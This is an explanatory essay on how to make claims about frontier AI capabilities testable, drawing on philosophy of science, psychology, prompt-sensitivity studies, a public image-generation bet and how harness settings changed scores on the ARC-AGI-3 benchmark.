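# Why claims about what frontier AI models can and cannot do resist refutation, and how to test them

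## What a capability claim says and how it survives contrary evidence

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do some kind of task, cannot do it, or does it reliably, such as "GPT-4 can pass the bar exam" or "language models cannot reason". Companies make these claims when they release a system, critics make them when they catch it failing, and regulators and buyers have to act on them. Disputes about them tend not to end, because anyone who dislikes a result can usually find a flaw in the test, such as an old model, a clumsy prompt, or an answer that was already in the training data. These objections are often correct, so nobody can dismiss them automatically.

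### Model, harness and product

Most of these disputes concern large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large collections of writing to take in text and produce more text. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. The term is imprecise. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, note that one definition depends on "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", which its proposers admit is vague.

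A prompt is the text someone gives the model, and a run is one attempt by the system at one task. Two runs from the same prompt can end differently because the software usually picks each word partly at random from candidates that the model has scored. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its standing instructions, memory and tools, such as web search. A product such as ChatGPT combines a model with a harness, content filters and default settings, and the company can change any of these without changing the product's name.

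The difference between product and model mattered in 2020, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both skeptics, looked for questions that OpenAI's GPT-3 would get wrong. They tested it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game whose makers had trained their version of GPT-3 further on adventure stories. Douglas Summers-Stay then put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly. It solved half of them, so only the other half still counted as evidence against the model itself.

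### Four claims that sound alike

The claim "It did this once" describes a single run, so only facts about that run can refute it: the answer was wrong, a person supplied the decisive step, or the run never took place. Later failures don't refute it, however many there are.

Saying that a system "can do this" is a stronger claim, and harder to pin down. It ordinarily means that under some reasonable set-up (a prompt, settings, tools) the system succeeds at tasks of this kind more often than chance would explain. To refute the claim by failures alone, a tester would have to try every reasonable set-up, which is impossible because there are endless possible prompts. Even with a fixed set-up, failures are inconclusive. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent run, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a system with a 1% success rate has about a 37% chance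 of failing 100 times in a row. No finite number of failures refutes the claim, though enough of them make it very unlikely.

"It does this reliably" is a claim about a success rate over a whole population of tasks, so failures count against it. One failure refutes "always", but refuting "nine times in ten" takes a larger sample. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) formalizes this idea using the probability P(*q*) that a model with a fixed computing budget answers task *q* correctly. If P(*q*) is below a tiny threshold ε, the task is out of reach in practice. If it reaches a higher threshold δ, set to exclude lucky guesses, the model solves the task stably. Results on tasks between the two thresholds vary from run to run. Many disputes about what a model "can" do probably arise from these tasks, because a booster (the party asserting the capability) can show a real success and a skeptic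 a real failure on the same question.

The claim "no such system can do this" covers every set-up and often a whole class of systems, including ones that nobody has built, so one genuine success refutes it. The narrower claim "this model cannot do this" is safer, because a success by next year's model doesn't contradict it. A success counts as genuine when luck, copying and human help are all poor explanations of it. For example, a program that picked every word at random would have a minute chance of printing a correct proof, but nobody would conclude that it could do mathematics.

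While experimenting with GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen summed up the asymmetry between successes and failures in a well-known slogan: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence" (Gwern, 2020). Sampling here means drawing outputs from the model. Gwern's evidence was that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, another prompt or setting eventually worked.

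The maxim is nearly right as logic, but in a debate it lets a model's promoters make claims that no test can refute, and people did use it that way. An early guide to prompting, *GPT-3*, told readers that a failure proves only that their prompt did not work. That advice gives no point at which to stop looking for a better prompt.

The maxim's claim about presence also needs qualifying, because a success often shows something narrower than the claim built on it. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, describe how GPT-4 could decode shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding text with them. Someone who saw only the decoding would naturally overstate the skill by saying that GPT-4 "can do shift ciphers".

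### What a failed test strikes

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be refutable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. The skeptic's strongest claim, "No such system can do this", meets that standard because a single success would refute it. The claim "It can do this" doesn't meet it if the set-up is left open, because no finite number of failed attempts would rule out success with a different set-up.

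Refutation is seldom that simple, however. Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine pointed out that a hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions. Suppose that a claim C and auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ together imply a result that does not appear. Then at least one of C, A₁, …, Aₙ is false, but logic alone does not determine which to drop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* calls this predicament "holist underdetermination".

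The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives an example from physics. In an experiment on the speed of light in water and in air, people saw a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one. Without background assumptions, the spots show nothing about the speed of light.

A tester who concludes from a wrong answer that a model cannot do a task has to assume that the right version was tested, the prompt was fair, the settings were sensible, the run was typical and the grading was sound. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, since unstable generation, ambiguous wording or software that misread the answer could each have caused the failure. Concluding from a correct answer that the model can do the task also requires assumptions,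 mainly that the question was new to the model and that nobody helped.

A blog post and its comments show how quickly people make these assumptions. In Gelman (2026), *Retroactively Validated Hype*, the statistician Andrew Gelman shared some puzzles from the economist Gary Smith, a regular critic of AI. In one of them, which Abhijit Mahabal had given to OpenAI's model o1, the knights and bishops in chess swap both places and moves, so only the names of the pieces change. The model described this as a new variant with new tactics to discover. Smith gave a chatbot a simpler puzzle, noughts and crosses on a grid turned 90 degrees, and it advised him on whether turning the grid left or right would be harder for experts.

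Commenters answered that o1 was long out of date and that a newer OpenAI model solved the chess puzzle immediately. Another found that Google's Gemini 3 failed in its default fast mode but corrected itself in its slower "thinking" mode. The same commenter questioned the better result because the puzzle was now on the internet, so the model might have seen the solution in training or found it by searching. These few readers had reasonably questioned three auxiliary assumptions, about the model's version, its settings and the novelty of the question.

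Gelman describes a cycle behind such exchanges. A company claims that AI can do something it cannot yet do, a year later AI can do it, and the hype is validated after the fact. But a later success is evidence about the later system. If the original claim was about o1, it is still false, even if the finding soon loses its practical interest. The same standard applies to skeptics. The failure of o1 is weak evidence about what language models in general can do, and the newer models' answers, if they really worked them out, refute the claim that no language model can do the task.

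According to Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Quine drew the drastic conclusion from this that a scientist can hold on to any theory "come what may". People arguing about AI often hold on to their claims in this way, so judging those claims requires some way of telling a good excuse from a bad one.

### Competence, performance and trying

Psychologists have worked for decades to find out what subjects know when those subjects cannot explain themselves. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies their main tool, the distinction between competence and performance, to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when asked to show it. Babies drop their toys as if they did not know that objects fall, yet they stare measurably longer when psychologists stage a puppet show in which an object floats without support.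 Their poor motor control had been hiding what they knew.

The distinction can also strengthen a negative finding. Chimpanzees do not learn to speak, but that might only reflect the shape of their throats. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing does not depend on the throat, this was better evidence that chimpanzees lack linguistic competence than their failure to speak.

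Firestone finds both patterns in image-recognition software. People can recognize an object from a small cropped patch, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks past a critical size. Neural networks had shown only a gradual decline, and one research team concluded that human vision worked in a fundamentally different way. But the patches came from experiments with human viewers. When Funke and colleagues derived patches from the networks' own responses, the networks showed the sharp drop too. Other researchers trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance, although they learned other visual relations easily. Firestone considers whether blurred vision, restricted answer options or a mismatched task could explain this failure, and concludes that none of them does. These networks date from the 2010s, so the lasting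 value is in the researchers' method of removing a suspected obstacle and testing again.

Comparisons between models and people can also go wrong by overestimating the people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of this error, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". A skeptic who treats one mistake as proof that a model is incompetent should ask how often a tired human expert makes the same mistake.

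A conditional account of ability makes the distinction more exact. Philosophers since G. E. Moore have explored the idea that a person is able to do something if they would do it if they tried. This idea is useful for language models even if they have no intentions. A model counts as trying when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. On this account, a model is able to do a task if there is some set-up under which, reliably and across the range of relevant questions, its output is correct whenever it tries.

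We can test whether a model is trying to do a task by varying the question. If it is trying, its answer should change when a relevant detail changes and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. Suppose a user tells a model to reply "81" to whatever comes next and then asks for 46 plus 35. The reply is correct, but it is still 81 when the user replaces 46 with 47, so the model did not get it by adding. The same test also exposes a memorized answer. Conversely, a refusal to write a computer virus is no evidence of inability, because the model made no attempt.

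The account has weaknesses. If training made a model refuse so completely that no prompt could get it to try, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say it had lost the ability. If a model tries on only a few questions, there is little evidence for judging its ability. An obvious way to abuse the account is to count every failure as a non-attempt. Evaluators can guard against this by deciding how to check for trying before anyone looks at the answers.

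### Telling a correction from an evasion

The philosopher Imre Lakatos worked on the general version of this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought that a naive reading of Popper made too much of the history of science look irrational, because scientists so often kept theories that, on that reading, they should have counted as refuted. Lakatos let scientists keep such a theory on one condition. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he says a theory is acceptable only if it leads to the discovery of novel facts.

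When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Adams and Le Verrier blamed an unseen planet, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune. Le Verrier later blamed another unseen planet, Vulcan, for an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but astronomers searched for it and never found it. Both explanations were reasonable when he proposed them, because astronomers knew where to look to test them. Continuing to invoke Vulcan would have been evasive only after the searches failed.

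So we can test any reply by asking what it predicts that nobody has yet checked. The table applies this test to the usual replies. Boosters mostly use the first four and skeptics the last three, though either side can blame an unwelcome result on luck.

| Reply | A fair correction when | An evasion when | What it should predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | The claim was about a newer system than the one that failed | The claim was about the system that failed | The newer system solves fresh tasks of the same kind |
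| Bad prompt | The wording misled, or left out something a competent person would need | Nobody produces a better prompt, or the better prompt gives away the answer | A stated prompt raises the score on new questions |
| Unlucky run | The claim is about a rate and the evidence is one run | The speaker reruns only unwelcome results | Repeated runs come out near a rate named beforehand |
| Wrong settings | The tester switched off something that the claim takes for granted | The speaker never names the right settings | The same kind of question succeeds under named settings |
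| Memorized answer | The question and its answer were public before training or open to search | The speaker says the same of questions that are demonstrably new | Success drops on new or altered questions |
| Human help | A person supplied the idea, fixed errors or picked the best of many attempts | The speaker counts merely posing the question as help | The system fails when it works from the question alone |
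| Not real reasoning | The speaker names a behavior that real reasoning would produce | The speaker would say it whatever the system did | The system fails on a named kind of task |

Blaming the prompt has the best record of the booster's replies to contrary evidence. Researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved models' scores on mathematics benchmarks, and Holtzman and Tan use this as their example of a falsifiable claim about prompting. But a prompt that fixes one failure can cause others that its advocate does not mention. After people had mocked GPT-3 for answering nonsense questions as if they made sense, a commenter known as "rictic" offered a prompt that had it reply "Yo be real" to nonsense. Davis, the skeptic in this case, made the new prediction that GPT-3 would then say the same to sensible questions. He tested this with a version of the prompt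 that also offered "I don't know" as an answer and included three worked examples. As he had predicted, GPT-3 sometimes dismissed meaningful questions, and it also answered "I don't know" to several quite easy ones. Davis reported every example that he ran with that prompt.

The complaint about settings can be just as precise. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* observed that at temperature 0 the model always gives its single most likely continuation. If that continuation is wrong, the tester will see the same error every time, even where sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always give the right one. Another participant asked how to do the ranking, and guessed that it needed direct access to GPT-3 that most of them lacked. The commenter's prediction was definite and testable in principle, but it was not much use to those readers without a way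 to rank the answers.

Some replies save one claim by giving up another. Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, describes an example from Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online information. Google's AI mode usually handled a common piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally presented it as true. Caulfield recommends follow-up prompts that ask for the evidence for and against. This is good advice, and it supports the claim that the model can handle the misinformation correctly. But using it as a defence means accepting that the first answer may be wrong, and a user who doesn't already suspect an error has no particular reason to ask again. The defence therefore gives up any claim that the first answer is reliable.

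The skeptics' explanation that models memorized the answers is testable, because it predicts that models should do better on old questions than on new ones. Rogers and Luccioni cite a study in which GPT models scored higher on older benchmarks than on newer ones, which they consider strong evidence that earlier results were inflated. It is evidence, but newer benchmarks may also be harder, so a cleaner test would match old and new questions for difficulty.

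"Not real reasoning" is the reply most likely to predict nothing. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a skeptic's forecast from the years after GPT-3, predicted that larger models would improve at abstract reasoning only in the sense that they would more easily produce text that sounds like the product of reasoning. No output could count against this, since a correct proof also sounds that way. But the forecast also included two testable predictions, that the models would stay weak at this relative to their other abilities and that little would come of it. Both have fared badly. Holtzman and Tan point to better results on complex mathematics from o1 and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers trained them to work through a problem before answering. Some critics argue that claims about AI reasoning are not refutable at all, which would include claims that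 models cannot reason.

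## Wording a claim so that a result could count against it

Claims such as "language models cannot reason" are hard to refute partly because the speaker hasn't said which model, which problems or how many mistakes would settle the matter, and so can decide after seeing the result. The remedy is to specify these details before running the test.

### The seven parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies seven things. The system is a particular model version and its harness. The task population is the full set of tasks the claim covers, from which the test items are drawn. Allowed help includes tools, web access and anything a person may do during a run. The budget limits attempts, time and money. The success threshold is the score at which the claim passes, the judge decides which answers count as correct, and the date is when the claim must be settled.

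Take the booster's slogan "AI can do your taxes". One testable version, with invented numbers, is:

> By April 1, 2027, version V of model M, using ordinary tax software and the tax office's published guidance, will prepare returns for 100 households drawn at random from volunteers whose only income is one salary. For each return, it gets one attempt, an hour and $5 of computing, and nobody helps it after the documents are uploaded. Two accountants who do not know who prepared the returns will find the tax due correct to within $10 on at least 95 of the returns.

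The booster has conceded a lot with this wording. The claim no longer covers people who are self-employed or own a rental property. A tax return counts as a failure if the model needed a second attempt or a person's help to get it right. If version V scores 90, the booster can't defend the claim by saying that next year's model will do better, because that would be a new claim.

The skeptic's slogan "language models cannot reason, they only repeat patterns" needs an extra step, because it doesn't mention a task. But if it is true, a model should often go wrong on a puzzle that looks familiar and isn't:

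> On March 1, 2027, version V of model M, at its highest reasoning setting and without web search, will attempt each of 100 puzzles once, with at most ten minutes per puzzle. Three puzzle-writers will have made them by changing one detail of a well-known puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong. A judge who sees only the model's answers and a key will find that it gave the usual answer on at least 20.

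This wording narrows "cannot" to a failure rate for one model. The skeptic can no longer prove the claim by posting a single funny mistake, and the claim is wrong if the model falls for only five of the puzzles.

People fall for altered puzzles too, so a skeptic who means that models fall for them more than people do needs a human comparison. So does a booster who calls a model "super-human." *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 such comparisons and found shortcomings in how researchers had made and documented them. Either side should say which people the model was compared with, what training they had, and whether they had the same time and tools as the model.

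*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends a similar list for interpreting a difference in scores as a difference in ability, and adds the decision the result will inform. That decision is the best guide to setting the threshold. Getting 95% of tax returns right may be acceptable if an accountant checks each one, but alarming if the software files them without review.

### Whether the tasks measure the ability

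A precise claim can still be about the wrong thing. If solving altered puzzles has little to do with reasoning, the skeptic could be right about the puzzles and learn nothing about reasoning. The test would lack construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score on a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule) is evidence for claims about the ability in question.

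*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a test can fail to measure the ability a claim is about. The tasks may cover only part of the ability, as when a test of whether a model can do "your taxes" includes only the returns of salaried households. Scores may also rise for reasons unrelated to the ability, for example because graders like fluent, wordy answers.

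Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers classed 48% of those definitions as contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its name implied, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. When a second reviewer went over 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so the percentages are imprecise, though only very large errors would make the practice look good.

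One of their examples shows how a respectable test can mislead. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle larger numbers.

Psychologists check a new test against older ones. Its scores should agree closely with scores on tests of the same ability, and less closely with scores on tests of other abilities. This is difficult in AI because hardly anyone has validated the older benchmarks either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) works around this by examining 56 benchmarks together. It checks whether scores agree closely among benchmarks meant to measure similar things, and less closely between groups meant to measure different things.

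Two "reasoning" benchmarks may also rank models in the same order simply because bigger models do better at nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) took results from a public leaderboard of language models and applied the method psychologists use to infer human abilities from test scores. The main "ability" this produced appeared to be little more than model size. Kearns then built a statistical model that separates size from ability and allows for measurement error. It predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data better than computer scientists' usual approach did.

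A more basic objection is that nobody agrees on what would count as reasoning. Even "mathematical ability" is ambiguous. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that a software engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist wants to compare it with human thought. *The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) argues that a test that looks only at outcomes cannot distinguish a system that has the mechanism behind an ability from one that gets the same results another way. It adds that if developers train systems to pass such tests, people gradually come to define the ability as whatever the tests reward.

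This is a good argument against concluding that a model reasons because it scored 90%. It is a much weaker argument against testing, because the two sides can leave "reasoning" undefined and still agree on an observable consequence that one expects and the other doesn't. Kalaitzidis himself proposes that reasoning should stay valid when familiar elements appear in new combinations, whereas pattern completion need not. He also accepts that his method should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict behavior in new conditions just as well. Whoever loses such a test can keep their opinion about what reasoning is, but can no longer use that consequence to support it.

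### When one wording stands in for the whole task

Even a claim as simple as "This model can count the items in a list of 20" leaves open what the items are and how the tester asks. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, gave GPT-4 random lists of 20 words, each either "mango" or "peach", and asked how many times "mango" appeared. GPT-4 was right 48% of the time. When they put the list before the question instead of after it, accuracy rose to 76%. With the original wording, accuracy was 30% when they used the words "airedale" and "aspidistra" instead, and 31% when "mango" made up about 70% of the list instead of half.

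They also asked GPT-4 to find the largest number in a list, find the median and sort the list, using three kinds of list. These are the success rates on lists of 21:

| Task | Numbers with two decimals | Two-digit whole numbers | Names paired with dollar amounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest | 94.4% | 100% | 86.6% |
| Find the median | 35.9% | 62.7% | 65.6% |
| Sort | 88.3% | 99.8% | 15.0% |

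Few people would have guessed that attaching names to the numbers would nearly double the score for medians but sharply lower the score for sorting. In multiplication, even the order of the numbers mattered. GPT-4 got 80% of products right when the four-digit number came before the two-digit number, and 69% when it came after.

Chance doesn't explain gaps of this size. Ball and colleagues generally ran 500 trials per condition, about 37,000 responses in all. The usual 95% margin of error for a success rate *q* over *N* trials is 1.96√(*q*(1 − *q*)/*N*), or about four percentage points for the 48% result. But that formula covers only random variation in which lists came up. It leaves out the effects of the wording and the choice of fruit, which plainly mattered, so the true margin for "can count" is larger by an unknown amount.

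Psychologists call this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Two experimenters might test whether people spell nouns better than verbs, when in fact there is no difference. Each tests plenty of people, but on only one set of nouns and one set of verbs. If one happens to pick easy nouns and the other easy verbs, they can reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. They sampled people properly but treated a few words as if they were the whole language. A tester who runs 500 lists through one prompt makes the same mistake by treating that prompt as if it represented all prompts.

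From the counting results alone, a booster could honestly have quoted 97% (lists of 10, the better wording) and a skeptic 7% (lists of 30, airedales). The scores are now out of date, and they describe GPT-4 in 2024 answering directly, without writing out its steps or using tools, on tasks that Ball and colleagues thought might be especially hard for its type of network. The same fallacy can occur with other models, and tools don't automatically remove it, since a model's decision to use a tool can itself depend on the wording. Testers can avoid it by making the wordings part of the task population, which means writing many and drawing from them at random, just as they draw the lists. A tester who has used only one wording should limit the claim to that wording.

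### A bet on five pictures

Betting is a good way to fix the terms of a claim, because people are reluctant to stake money until they know what would count as losing. In June 2022, OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, was bad at compositionality, which means combining parts into the right whole. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside them, it drew roughly the right objects in the wrong arrangement. The blogger Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such problems. A commenter called Vitor thought the failure showed a lack of real understanding, and that truly solving it looked "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level AI.

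Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms they settled on. On June 1, 2025, the best image generator that either man could get access to would produce ten images for each of five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
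- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct "in every particular". Gwern Branwen would judge any disagreement.

This pass mark required accurate details but little reliability, so it mainly tested whether a model *can* draw such scenes. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in fifteen would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one correct image for any given prompt, and so about an even chance of winning the bet.

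In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), Alexander claimed victory because Google's Imagen had, by his own scoring, managed the cat, the llama and the basketball. But Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, which the terms did not mention, and he made allowances for a robot that didn't look much like a farmer. The limit of ten images was easier to apply. PARTI, another Google model, got two prompts right within the limit and a third on its eleventh image, so Alexander gave it a score of two.

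Readers protested, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, asked ten of its raters to judge the Imagen pictures. Nine accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on whether the object behind the llama was a bell on its tail, and nobody accepted the fox or the farmer. The company also had raters describe pictures without seeing the prompts. In the descriptions it published, nobody mentioned lipstick or put the bell on the llama's tail. Nobody mentioned a factory in the cat picture, although most of the raters who knew the prompt accepted the factory. A judge who knows what should be in a picture seems more likely to see it, so the terms should have said whether the judge would see the prompt. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

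In January 2024, Surge AI tested two newer models. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer, and none of Midjourney's fifty images passed. The Metaculus forecasting question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) had shown a community estimate of 90% that a model would satisfy Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, in 2023. Forecasters had to predict how strictly Chen would judge as well as how good the models would be. The judging was still uncertain late in 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander later gave a December 2024 set of Imagen 3 pictures three.

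On the agreed day, a reader ran the prompts through ChatGPT 4o, and by Alexander's count it got all five right on the first try. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. He agreed that Alexander had clearly won, and Vitor conceded.

| Part | What the terms said | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| System | The best image generator on the day, at Alexander's choice | Held |
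| Task population | Five published prompts | Settled the bet, but not whether success extended to other scenes |
| Allowed help | Nothing | Alexander swapped people for robots in 2022 and later wrote that both sides had agreed to it; Vitor denied this |
| Budget | Ten images per prompt | Held |
| Success threshold | One fully correct image for each of three prompts | The count held; "correct in every particular" needed a judge |
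| Judge | Gwern, if the two disagreed | Surge AI stepped in for the early rounds; Gwern confirmed the final one |
| Date | June 1, 2025 | Held, once Alexander had withdrawn his early claim |

Words such as "red", "holding" and "farmer" caused trouble, as did a substitution that nobody had foreseen, but the numerical terms mostly did not. Publishing the terms in advance, an informal kind of pre-registration, also mattered because readers could see that the 2022 claim did not meet them.

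Neither man's original slogan held up well. "A few months" became two and a half to three years, depending on the judge. A system that few would call human-level AI drew the scenes Vitor had accepted as a test, although he could still say that drawing five scenes is not a true solution.

Gary Marcus, who was not part of the bet, made much the same point in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He granted that Alexander had won but denied that this showed mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so they or the images could have been used in training, and five successes don't establish a general skill. To demonstrate the weakness, he asked ChatGPT 4o to draw five characters in a row, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times.

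He is right to reject the inference, which commits the fixed-effect fallacy again by treating five prompts as representative of all possible scenes. His evidence for memorization is weaker. His new scenes were also much harder than the old ones, and he reports that the same model correctly drew a new scene of ordinary difficulty, in which a scientist in a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee. Complexity explains that pattern at least as well as memorization does. Models have since drawn busier scenes. Willison (2026) shows an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle, but a single image shows little more than that the model did this once.

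Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that clear failures of composition would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The bet has a date, and it suggests a limit on search effort, since Marcus says he found half a dozen failures in less than an hour. But it doesn't define the set of scenes to be tested, and a skeptic who may keep inventing scenes until one fails has the same advantage as a booster who may keep generating images until one succeeds. To make the bet fair, the two sides could have a third person write 50 new scenes to an agreed recipe (say, four characters with one unusual feature each) before anyone sees a picture, and then agree how many the model must get wrong for Marcus to win.

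## Specifying the system under test

The first part of a testable claim is the system, and a model's name is not enough to describe it. A tester also chooses a harness, a level of reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering), whether to provide tools, and a budget. Changing any of these can change the score. In September 2026, one model scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of puzzle games, and the main difference was what the harness let it keep from one move to the next.

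The games belong to a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3. The dispute over them is worth following closely because both sides published their settings.

### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of games, in March 2026. Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by pressing one of a few keys or clicking on a cell and seeing what changes. An easy first level introduces the game, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols so that prior knowledge would help as little as possible (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games on which the foundation tests commercial models, and 55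 private games for its competition.

The score depends on how few actions the model takes. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished a level, and *a* is the number the model used, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with the ratio capped at 1.15. A model that takes twice *h* actions earns 25%, and one that takes ten times *h* earns 1%. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a five-level game, so a model that finishes only the first three levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average over all games. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model loses no points for thinking at length or, if it has tools, for writing code. Two systems with equal scores may therefore have used very different amounts of computation.

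The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48%. At launch the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

The foundation originally planned to publish official scores without a harness, which in practice meant a very thin one with a short prompt telling the model to win the game, no tools, and a rule that each reply would carry over to the next turn. It worried that a more elaborate harness could contain its builder's understanding of the games. To show this, it released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

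The foundation also hired researchers to build general harnesses around three of the public games, and then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Neither game was among the three that the researchers had worked with, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another. The foundation nevertheless concluded that gains from engineered harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. The example also shows, as the foundation accepted, that Opus 4.6 could solve a game on which its official score was zero.

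### What the harness took from GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The company found this strange because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

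The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Before they reply, OpenAI's models write out reasoning that the user doesn't see. That reasoning stays in the conversation in training and in products such as ChatGPT. Suppose that on its twelfth move the model works out that touching a blue block opens a door, and plans the next six moves. On the thirteenth it can see the grid, its past moves and the brief notes it attached to them. If those notes leave out the plan, it has to work out the game again. OpenAI saw this in the game records, where the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress.

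The second feature was rolling truncation: once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 grids fill the limit. In a longer game, the harness first deleted messages from the early levels, which teach the basic rules. The model had already lost its reasoning about those levels, and now it also lost the moves and results it could have used to reconstruct that reasoning. It also played much of each game with its context (the text it can take in at once) nearly full, which can slightly impair performance.

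OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, in which the system summarizes a conversation that has grown too long and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure and charge for text). It thought less before each move because it no longer had to start from scratch.

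This is a fair version of the "wrong settings" reply, because OpenAI named the settings, any customer could switch them on, and the explanation predicted better scores on games that nobody had yet tried with them. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and on public games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the official 30.2% for Anthropic's newer Opus 5, which came from the semi-private games. With the same official harness, Sol had scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games were probably easier for it, and the comparison with Opus 5 favored it by an unknown amount.

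In his response, which The Decoder also reported, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, and accepted general settings that any customer could use. He granted that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

### Two scores for the same model

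When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the foundation tested it both ways on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing long conversations, which for Astra meant retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort:

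| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

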